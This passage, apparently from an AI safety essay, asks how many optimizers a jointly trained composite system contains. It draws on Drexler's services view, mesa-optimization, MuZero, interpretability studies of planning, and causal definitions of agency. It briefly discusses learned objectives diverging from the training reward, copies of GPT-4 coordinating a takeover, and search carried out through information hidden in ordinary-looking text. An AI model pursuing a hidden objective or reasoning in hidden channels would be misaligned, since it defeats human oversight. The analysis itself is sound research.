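Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, and in it he didn't anticipate foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One critic argued in 2023 that this was a serious gap. The critic read the report as describing developers who train a new model from scratch for each job, which is extremely wasteful when training is expensive.

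In the critic's invented example, automating one task costs $1 trillion, so automating ten costs $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion. Companies would therefore prefer the general model. Most services would then be adapted from a few general models, and a flaw in one of those models could appear in every service adapted from it. The critic still expected some specialisation because a large general model costs more to run than a small single-task one, which is another form of Drexler's cost argument.

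In his own review of the report, also from 2023, Drexler accepted much of this. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many. He thought this weakened but did not defeat his argument that putting broad abilities in one system adds complexity, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. He wrote that the abstract point about systems of agents and utility functions still held but was far from reassuring, because a model that can imitate all sorts of people could also imitate a very dangerous agent. But he also thought that general abilities made it easier to give a model a focused role, and that practical systems still used several models and tools together.

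Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought that events had counted against Drexler's view. This participant argued that copies of GPT-4 had the same memories, more or less the same values and no factions, so if they tried to take over the world, they would act as something close to one agent. The critic replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service that didn't plot with its copies, and that its values could vary with the prompt. Neither point settles how many optimizers there are, because even identical copies can work against each other, as two copies of a chess program do when they play on opposite sides.

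Drexler still holds this view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his recent essays, he writes that systems with several components have become dominant and that "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks. He compares them to the institutions that sent people to the Moon, in which planners proposed, managers chose, teams carried out limited jobs and no unified agent controlled the whole. He allows that someone may build an AI that pursues goals as an integrated agent, but he thinks this would result from design choices, not from high ability alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, a newsletter about AI research, credits him with seeing before ChatGPT that people's first contact with powerful AI would come through a collection of services.

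A sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, lists questions he says little about, such as when people would want agents even if they had plenty of good services, and what to make of the trend toward very big models that only a few companies can afford. The first question is awkward for him because people might still build agents even if services can do the work.

### Modules trained on one reward

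In Drexler's terms, the searcher, the summariser and the writer together look like one service, because they do one bounded task, answering a question, and then stop. They also form a chain, and he thinks end-to-end training works for systems of that kind. He argues that such a service remains separate from others, such as a translator or a route planner, and his argument doesn't require three separate agents inside it.

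Even if we apply his argument inside the service, much of it fails. If the two search services that flooded the database are each rewarded with the sum of both scores, each gets 6 when both hold back, 4 when one floods, and 2 when both flood. Holding back is then best for each service whatever the other does. The conflict came from the separate scores, and a shared reward removes it. Nor does training raise the problem of how to combine the modules' utilities, because the developers have already chosen a single number as the reward.

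Drexler's point about fixed functions has a similar weakness. Drexler says that a service with fixed behaviour can't negotiate or adapt itself to another agent's purpose, and this is true of our three modules once the company deploys them. But joint training has already adjusted each module to the other two over a great many steps. A critic trained on the same final reward as the system it criticises is also a much less independent check than one rewarded for finding mistakes.

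Other parts of the argument do carry over. A shared reward is still a training signal that the modules may never represent, and the modules may stay specialised. Drexler describes a translation system in which a managing component passes pieces of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks all started with the same design and came to specialise in different features of language during training, without anyone assigning those specialties. So one objective can produce parts that do quite different things, but this doesn't show that there are many optimizers, since the lobes of a brain are specialised too.

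The harder case is a set of services with separate customers that developers jointly fine-tune, such as the language model with its translator and auto-correct. After a little shared training, each service would still have a task we could name and test on its own, but with enough of it, the services would become modules of one larger system. Drexler allows some shared training but gives no threshold for when the services become one system. He lists the use of end-to-end learning in structured systems as a topic for further inquiry and warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

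His case is therefore strongest for services that developers train and test separately, each on its own bounded task. For modules trained on one reward, it gives some reason to doubt that the whole has open-ended goals, because the task is bounded, but very little reason to count the modules as separate optimizers. A bounded service could still contain something that searches, as a chess program searches for good moves until the game ends.

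## The view that it depends on whether search is learned inside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies and so on) for those that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. A chess program that compares possible moves and plays the best one is an optimizer in this sense. Because the definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, two systems could behave identically even if only one of them is an optimizer.

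"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a model a mesa-optimizer when gradient descent produces it and it meets this definition. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below", because the model sits one level below the optimizer that trained it. The objective that guides the model's search is its mesa-objective. On this view, we count the optimizers in a jointly trained system by counting the searches that run in it, which requires looking inside the system.

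Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole trained network, and warn readers not to picture a small agent inside it. That convention works well for a single network, but in a system with a searcher, a summariser and a writer, we also have to ask whether a search belongs to one module or to the whole system.

### Why one loss leaves the count open

Suppose training does produce a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues relate its objective to the base objective in two lines:

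θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the policy that the parameters θ produce, meaning the rule that turns inputs into outputs. "Argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The first line describes training, which picks the parameters whose behaviour does best on the base objective. The second describes the trained system, which picks the behaviour that does best on its mesa-objective. (They assume for simplicity that both do this perfectly.)

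The mesa-objective doesn't appear in the first line, so a searcher that looks for encyclopaedia pages could earn the same reward in training as one that looks for pages containing the answer.

The number of searches is open for the same reason, although there is one base objective however many searches training produces. If training produces a collection of heuristics and no search, only the first line applies. If it produces searches in two modules, the second line applies separately to each.

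Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of when training will favour search at all. Imagine N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total amount of optimization P to spend. It spends f(x) of this on building a system that can do x units of searching for itself, and divides the rest among the N tasks as ready-made habits. Each task then gets:

(P − f(x))/N + x

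The effort that goes into habits has to be divided among the tasks, whereas the search is fully available for every task. Suppose the total effort, P, is 100, and building a search of power x takes f(x) = x² of that effort. With two kinds of task, the best x is 1, and almost all the effort goes into habits. With ten, the best x is 5, and a quarter of the effort goes into building the search. For this reason, *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that keeping systems to narrow tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely.

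The formula treats x as one quantity, so it doesn't show which module would do the searching. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that search is more likely where a system can store intermediate results, and less likely where training penalises long computation. In the question-answering system, the searcher picks from an open-ended set of queries and, in some designs, can look at the results before it tries again. The summariser only reads passages and writes a note. If training produces a search anywhere, the searcher seems the most likely place, though this is only a guess.

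It's also possible that habits would be enough. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic suspected that a big enough network, trained enough, could play chess well using only heuristics. Another commenter replied with a game in which players take turns adding a letter to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after each turn. The scrambling leaves no obvious pattern to learn, so it's hard to see how anyone could play well without trying out possible moves. Questions about American football are much more predictable than this game.

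### Four layouts for the same three modules

Joint training might not teach any part of the question-answering system to search among options. The searcher could turn "nephew of" into a query about someone's family, the summariser keep any sentence that shares a name with the question, and the writer copy out the number before the word "yards". Nothing in the system would compare options, so it would contain no optimizers.

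Alternatively, only one module might search over possible actions. Suppose the searcher drafts five queries about Ivory Lee Brown, predicts what each would return, and sends the one most likely to find a page that names a relative. The summariser and the writer produce their outputs without comparing alternatives. The system then contains one optimizer, whose objective is to find pages that name relatives rather than to produce correct answers. Calling the whole system an optimizer for this reason is a bit like calling a car an optimizer because it has a satnav. It isn't exactly wrong, but the other two modules play no part in choosing the query.

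Two modules might also run separate searches for different things. The searcher could look for queries that return tables of statistics, while the writer drafts several answers and picks the one closest in wording to the note. This works well in training because the tables contain the right numbers and the notes repeat them. If someone asks why Peterson left Oklahoma early, the searcher fetches more tables and the writer picks the answer worded most like a table. That system contains two optimizers with two mesa-objectives, neither of which is the reward.

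Sharing parameters between modules can change the number of optimizers, even if the reward stays the same. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host asked Hubinger about a person who makes a plan for the year, decides as part of it to play Go, and then plans moves during the game. Hubinger thought this person was still one optimizer. If the same machinery does the planning each time, it is one optimizer that optimizes for different things at different points. By that rule, when developers use one language model in three roles, as Chen and colleagues did, a single learned search could serve all three roles and count as one optimizer. Modules with separate parameters would each need their own machinery.

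Finally, one search might run across all three modules. The searcher proposes five queries, the summariser writes a note for each, and the writer rates how well each note supports an answer. If the ratings are 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the system answers from the second note. The searcher proposes options without comparing them, and the writer rates options it didn't propose, so neither is an optimizer alone. The whole system is an optimizer because it proposes options, scores them and chooses one, so the answer "one optimizer" fits this case best.

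Even then, the objective would depend on both the writer's ratings and how the system uses them, and these could be in different modules. The host of AXRP described a badly written program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes it. The program finds the shortest path, and Hubinger agreed that its real objective is the opposite of the one its labels suggest. Similarly, if our system answered from the lowest-rated note, it would select for whatever the writer rates as bad.

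### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, already spreads a search over several modules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it combines three learned functions. The representation function turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy, which rates how promising each move looks, and a value, which estimates how well the game will go from there.

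The developers train all three together on one loss:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the current position and the next five steps, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The gradient flows back through every step and all three functions. A hidden state only has to support good predictions and need not resemble a board, so training can give the functions an encoding that only they use, as it could with the summariser and the writer.

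The search is ordinary code, a Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current hidden state, it follows one line of imagined moves after another, calling the dynamics function to step forward and the prediction function to evaluate each position it reaches. It runs 800 of these simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and it favours the moves it explored most often. MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, in Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero had the rules of each game and MuZero had to learn how the games worked.

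By the definition, MuZero at play is one optimizer, and none of its parts is an optimizer alone. The dynamics function never picks a move. The prediction function rates moves and positions but doesn't explore them. The tree search explores positions and picks moves, but without the learned functions it would have no positions to explore and no scores to compare. The scores can come from one part while the search runs in another, because the definition requires only that the system represent the objective somewhere.

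However, joint training isn't what makes MuZero an optimizer. AlphaZero runs a similar search using the real rules instead of a learned dynamics function, and it is just as much an optimizer. If someone removed the tree search from MuZero, the remaining parts would still have been trained together on one loss, but they might not search at all. Schrittwieser and colleagues came close to testing this on Atari games by allowing only one simulation, so that the policy alone chose each move. MuZero still played well. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search, which makes sense because training pushes the policy to match the search's choices. The policy could have learned habits or a small search of its own, and we can't tell which from the game scores.

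It is unclear whether MuZero counts as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues discuss programmed search as a way to reduce the need for mesa-optimizers, since the system already has a search. But later in the paper they apply the term to a system that combines learned reward prediction with programmed search.

The label makes little difference to how many optimizers we count, because part of MuZero searches either way. To predict MuZero's behaviour, it is more useful to know that the objective is a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar positions.

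### A Sokoban network that learned to plan

People wrote MuZero's search procedure, but the best evidence that gradient descent can produce one unaided comes from Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban well. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Its design includes no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure, yet it behaved as if it planned. For instance, it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reported a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps.

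A complicated set of habits might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network's internal computations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from the numbers a network computes as it runs. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, and they did about equally well at all three layers. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the network had five extra steps to compute before moving, these routes became more accurate over those steps.

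A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so they also intervened on the network. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for redirecting the player and 200 for redirecting a box. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then edited its internal numbers, adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the first, second and third layers, the network solved 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% of the player levels by the long route, and 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6% of the box levels. With patterns from untrained probes, the average success rate never exceeded 34%.

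The network had a plan and acted on it, but that isn't quite the same as searching. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

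A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), came to a different view. It inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, and found 59 that held parts of planned routes. Wiping the memory of those 59 cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

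They then worked out much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. Some weights start short path segments next to boxes and targets, and others extend the segments forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a segment runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. To check their account, they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. With this change, the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, solved a 40×40 level.

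That gives us options and a way of choosing between them, but the objective is harder to identify. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so a long route should score worse than a short one, but the strength of a planned route doesn't reflect its length. The network favours short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer whose learned value differs from its reward in a harmless way. This seems fair if the strength of a path counts as an explicit objective, but no score inside the network represents the preference for short routes.

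The result matters for composite systems because the search is spread across all three layers. Each layer has its own parameters and holds parts of the plan, and the three trained together. If we called the layers modules, this would be a single search that nobody programmed, carried out by several modules. The comparison is limited because the layers all work on the same board and the last feeds back into the first, so the network can improve half-finished plans over repeated passes. The searcher, the summariser and the writer pass short texts in one direction, and they would need several rounds to do anything similar.

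### Chess and language models

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a programmed tree search, but they examined the network alone. One of their methods, activation patching, replaces some of a network's internal numbers with those from another input to see how the output changes. Patching at the squares where future moves would land had unusually large effects on the output. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

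Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies a lot with the position. If that amounts to search, the full engine contains a learned search inside a programmed one. The engine would then count as two optimizers under Hubinger's rule about machinery, even though both help to win the same game.

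A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to see whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden, and concluded that learned priors override it. So even if we found a search inside our searcher, we would still have to check that this search determines which query the searcher sends.

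The modules in a question-answering system would usually be language models, for which the evidence is patchier. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts a study that traced planning in a model writing poems among the strongest evidence so far. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) accepts that Claude planned on a rhyming task, but reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, solved the same task by improvising. It also finds that training a model to follow instructions refines planning that the base model already does.

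*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if the model represents a later word in advance and that representation affects the words leading up to it. For example, a model that will answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. Adding an average difference between two sets of activations changed both the planned word and the words before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between detecting information with a probe and showing by patching where the model uses it. It cites evidence that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the plan for a rhyme moves to the line break.

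Planning for a rhyme or for "a" versus "an" does not require search, since a model can settle on "elephant" without comparing it to other words. These studies also looked at single models, so they don't show how joint training would divide planning among several. Researchers could use the same methods on a composite system, where a search that ran across modules might be easier to detect because the candidate notes would pass between them as text. They could raise the rating of one note and see whether the system switched to it.

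### What counts as a search

Ngo has objected that it isn't obvious what "doing internal search" means for networks trained by small local steps. The Sokoban work partly supports this objection. Two studies of the same network, by overlapping teams, differed on whether it searches. Better measurements settled part of the disagreement, but part of it is about whether competition between path segments counts as evaluating plans. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

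On AXRP, Hubinger defended looking at the mechanism anyway. He gave the example of a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, the model might get lost, find the exit, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. To predict which it will do, we need to know what kinds of internal structure gradient descent favours, and he thought a definition based only on behaviour made that hard to study.

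Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* draws a different distinction, between direct and amortised optimizers. A direct optimizer works out a good response to each new situation on the spot, as a tree search does. An amortised optimizer learns a general mapping from situations to good responses, so most of the computation happens in training and each use takes little. Suppose a direct search for a good query takes 1,000 units of computation, while a network that writes queries takes a million units to train and 1 unit per use. Beyond about a thousand questions, the network uses less computation in total.

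Many systems, including AlphaGo and MuZero, combine direct and amortised optimization. In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that has appeared inside a system trained as an amortised optimizer. If the searcher, the summariser and the writer are all fully amortised, the system contains no optimizers in Hubinger's sense, however good its answers are.

Conjecture thought that a powerful direct optimizer would be hard to fit into one pass through a network, because a pass has a fixed length and tree search has to branch and repeat. Some commenters found this too confident, and Leela's look-ahead suggests that a network can do at least a little planning in one pass. But a search could form across several passes if earlier ones leave information for later ones, either in a scratchpad or hidden in ordinary-looking text. Composite systems have many places to leave it. A searcher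 that reads its results and tries again can keep one candidate while it produces the next, and joint training favours modules that use these channels well.

Tom Everitt, another AI safety researcher, has argued that systems without internal search belong in the discussion too. A network trained to play Atari games can behave as if it were trying to raise its score, even in some new situations, without searching as it plays. And knowing the objective of a system that does search may not help us predict its behaviour. If MuZero's dynamics function is wrong about an unfamiliar position, MuZero will pick moves that suit its incorrect model rather than the actual game. One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that knowing the mechanism at least helps us predict where such failures will occur. That is an advantage only if we can find the mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues found much of it in a network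 with 1.29 million parameters, but language models have billions, so people who want to count optimizers in systems of that size have to rely mostly on behaviour.

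## The view that it depends on which description predicts behaviour

Counting optimizers by behaviour means comparing how well different descriptions of a system predict what it does. We could describe the searcher, the summariser and the writer as one agent, three agents or a bundle of habits. These descriptions would predict much the same answers to questions like those in training, so we need to compare what they predict will happen when something changes.

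### Recovering from a disturbance

In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from a much wider set of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess, x, and adjusts it step by step to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with a different positive number while the program is running, the next steps still bring it to about 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable halfway through.

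A ball rolling in a valley also meets the definition, since it ends up at the bottom even if someone nudges it. Billiard balls don't, because a nudge changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't either, because nothing brings back a drop of water that gets out.

The definition applies to a whole system, and Flint thought it often makes no sense to ask which part does the optimizing. A tree grows toward its full size, and keeps growing if someone cuts off a branch, but no part of the tree is the optimizer. A person trying to earn money would fail without a liver, but that doesn't make the liver an optimizer of income. By the same reasoning, a composite system could be an optimizing system even if none of its modules were.

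Suppose someone replaces the searcher's query about Ivory Lee Brown with gibberish. If the system searches only once, the summariser gets useless pages and the answer is wrong. If the searcher can look at the results and try again, the system may still find the correct answer, 1,925 yards. Both designs could have the same three modules and the same training reward, but only the one that can search again corrects itself in use. During training, either design is part of a larger system that corrects itself. If someone scrambled some of the searcher's parameters, gradient descent would probably repair most of the damage.

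Some readers thought the definition was too broad. For example, it would include a metal bar, which moves toward an even temperature from almost any starting pattern. The definition may also be too narrow, because a program that solves for the minimum algebraically, in a single step, has no intermediate guess to disturb. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds that the definition doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment, which we need to know to count agents.

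### Treating a system as rational

The idea that prediction settles the matter has a longer history in philosophy. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We can use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We can also assume that it will do what its designers meant it to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. For instance, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight by assuming it knows that it would lose a rook.

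Dennett argued that any system really has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thought this was an objective fact about the system, but one that we can discover only by treating it this way and checking how well our predictions hold up.

He also thought it works for many things, including clams, apple trees, thermostats and even lightning, which he said "wants" to find the best way to the ground. If that were enough to make something an agent, the searcher, the summariser and the writer would each be one, and so would the whole system, and we still wouldn't know how many agents to count.

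The single-agent description of a composite system has to predict something that we couldn't predict as easily from its modules. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is warm enough predicts nothing beyond "it switches off at 20 degrees". Saying that a chess computer wants to keep its rook is far more useful, because the alternative is to trace millions of instructions.

### Responding when actions have different effects

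Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into an experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow as well as a plug, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

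Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left.

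Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments by distinguishing what happens on one occasion from the rule that produces it. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, and the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

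In a further test, to find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The test can also reveal influences that are easy to miss in a diagram of the system. Some researchers had proposed scoring a recommender system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But developers would usually build that model from data on how people react to recommendations. If people started reacting differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations the system learned to make. By this test, the system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way through the learned user model.

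### Two agents in an actor-critic system

An actor-critic system has two learned parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's score is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the predicted reward, so the critic does best when it predicts accurately.

Suppose an experimenter changes how the actions affect the world but holds the critic's predictions fixed. The actor's best choice stays the same, because its score depends only on those predictions, but the critic's best predictions change. Kenton and colleagues' method therefore identifies two agents, since the two parts respond to different changes and are optimized for different scores.

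From the outside, though, the system seems to have a single aim, to get reward. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram with only the action, the resulting state and the reward. It contains one agent, which maximizes reward, and they considered it accurate but less detailed. They warned against a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery, because it implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world, which is wrong in practice.

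The method groups decisions by the score they serve, so it merges agents that share one. The paper gives the example of a person and a robot assistant who both want the person's preferences satisfied. The method reports one agent, which the paper treats as a mistake. The searcher, the summariser and the writer in the question-answering system also share a reward, so the method would report one agent whether or not they behaved like one.

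### When one agent can stand in for several

Kenton and colleagues did not explain what justifies replacing two agents with one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, proposes a condition for doing so. It uses the same distinction between object-level variables and mechanisms, and lets the mechanisms respond to one another. A solution is a setting of the mechanisms in which each one fits all the others, such as an equilibrium in a game.

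They then define an agent. Call the setting of all the other mechanisms the context, c. A rationality relation gives, for each context, the policies that a decision-maker with a particular utility function U might choose. If the decision-maker plays a best response, these are the policies that maximize its expected utility in that context:

s is allowed in c if and only if s maximizes E[U | s, c]

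A mechanism is an agent with utility U if its policy is allowed in every context. This requires much more than doing well in the context we observe. The rock that blocks the pipe does well in one context and badly in most others.

To exclude some of the trivial cases that a constant utility function allows, they define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts when given the same inputs. This excludes the rock, but anything that responds to its context, however pointlessly, can still qualify with a constant utility function. The definition is therefore informative only if we specify the utility before testing for it.

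The last step is to compare a detailed model with a simpler one. We have to say which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, how to translate their values (the mapping τ), and how to translate interventions on their mechanisms (the mapping ω). The simple model is a valid abstraction if:

P(τ(V)) after intervention y = P(V*) after intervention ω(y)

Here V stands for the detailed variables, V* for the simple ones, and y for any intervention that ω covers, including no intervention. Intervening on the detailed system, letting it settle and translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the simple model also has a counterpart in the detailed one.

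Researchers who study how neural networks work internally use a similar standard. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that an algorithm can stand in for a network when the two have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning they would also respond the same way to changes that haven't happened.

### The actor-critic case in numbers

Suppose the world has two states, 0 and 1, and the actor has two actions, also 0 and 1. State 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, and state 1 does so with probability 0.9. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The critic's squared error is lowest, on average, when it predicts the average reward, so its predictions are:

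q(0) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

q(1) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69

The actor picks action 1. Now swap the reward chances, so that state 0 pays with probability 0.9 and state 1 with probability 0.2. Once the critic has readjusted, its predictions are:

q(0) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

q(1) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The actor switches to action 0.

The simple model contains one agent and no critic. The agent picks whichever action has the higher expected reward, so it chooses action 1 before the swap and action 0 after it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves (Proposition 17) that the two models agree for every choice of these four probabilities, and that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.

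The actor and the critic have different objectives, and neither maximizes the reward itself, but together they behave like a single reward-maximizer. The parts of a system can therefore form one agent, in this sense of the word, without sharing an objective, which matters for the view that one training objective makes one optimizer.

### What the single-agent model leaves out

The match in Proposition 17 covers changes to the rewards, to the effects of actions and to the actor's choice, but not changes to the critic, which has no counterpart in the single-agent model. Suppose someone tampers with the critic in the original setup so that it always predicts 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1. The actor then picks action 0 and gets an average reward of 0.27, when it could have had 0.69. The two-agent model predicts this mistake, but the single-agent model can't represent the tampering, so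 it still predicts action 1.

By the definition, this doesn't count against the abstraction, since ω covers only some interventions. But it does mean that the answer "one agent" holds only for those interventions. The same would be true of the question-answering system. Treating it as one agent that seeks correct answers might predict how it would behave after retraining with a different search engine. It wouldn't predict the effect of replacing only the summariser with last year's version, though a description of the separate modules might.

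The match also requires the critic to have finished readjusting, which a real critic might never do. Suppose a critic stores a separate prediction for each action, and the actor always takes the action with the higher prediction. Before the swap, the predictions are 0.27 for action 0 and 0.69 for action 1. After it, the actor keeps taking action 1, and the critic gradually lowers its prediction for that action to 0.41. That is still higher than 0.27, so the actor never tries action 0, and the critic's prediction for action 0 never rises to its new value of 0.83. The single-agent model predicts action 0, but this system would keep choosing action 1 forever. If the actor occasionally tried an action at random, the critic would eventually learn the new value, but the single-agent model's prediction would be wrong until then.

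Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe the equilibrium but not how the parts reach it. They also note that when several agents learn at once, their strategies can cycle without settling. One option is to relax the standard of rationality, so that a policy only has to be nearly optimal or follow from a particular learning rule, and then ask whether the single-agent model matches under that looser standard. Another of their examples shows that the choice of standard can change the answer even when the parts share a payoff.

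It may also be better to ask how well a description predicts behaviour than to demand a perfect match. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a policy against a given utility function. Among policies that achieve various levels of that utility but are otherwise as random as possible, the method finds the one that best predicts the scored policy's choices. A mouse that can go in two directions and always heads for the cheese scores 1 bit. A mouse that does so nine times out of ten scores about 0.53, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

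We could score a composite system like this twice, once with a single utility function for the whole system and once with a separate one for each module. The separate functions would have more freedom to fit the data, so a slightly better score would be only a weak reason to prefer them.

### Parts that no longer respond

Proposition 16 gives conditions under which no new agent can appear at the higher level. It concerns one variable in the simple model, such as the system's answer, and assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction. The mechanisms behind that variable must be independent, meaning that each keeps the same setting whatever the others do. The translation of the variable's inputs must also be one-to-one, so that different inputs in the detailed model never become the same input in the simple one. If all these conditions hold, the variable is not a non-trivial agent, whatever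 its supposed utility function.

To prove this, take any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each can be produced by some intervention on the detailed system. The mechanisms behind the answer are the same in both cases, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. This step assumes that the simple model keeps every input that the parts respond to. The one-to-one translation preserves this, so the answer in the simple model also depends on its inputs in the same way in both contexts. A non-trivial agent has to behave differently in at least two contexts, so this variable cannot be one.

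The condition on inputs is needed because merging them can make fixed habits look like adaptation. Suppose the searcher always sends one sort of query for sports questions and another for politics questions, but the simple model records only that someone asked a question. If the share of sports questions falls from 90% to 10%, the searcher's behaviour appears to change greatly in the simple model, even though its rule is the same.

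The proposition has an awkward consequence for a deployed system with fixed parameters. If the search engine starts ranking pages differently, the searcher still turns questions into queries by the same rule, and the summariser and writer still turn the question and the pages into an answer by the same rules. Under the proposition's conditions, neither the query nor the answer is a non-trivial agent. The whole system can't respond to a change in how the world works either, because none of its three parts can.

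Kenton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single systems. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, so they don't count it as an agent. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. For the same reason, they treat the process of training by reward as an agent but say the trained policy, once frozen, generally isn't one.

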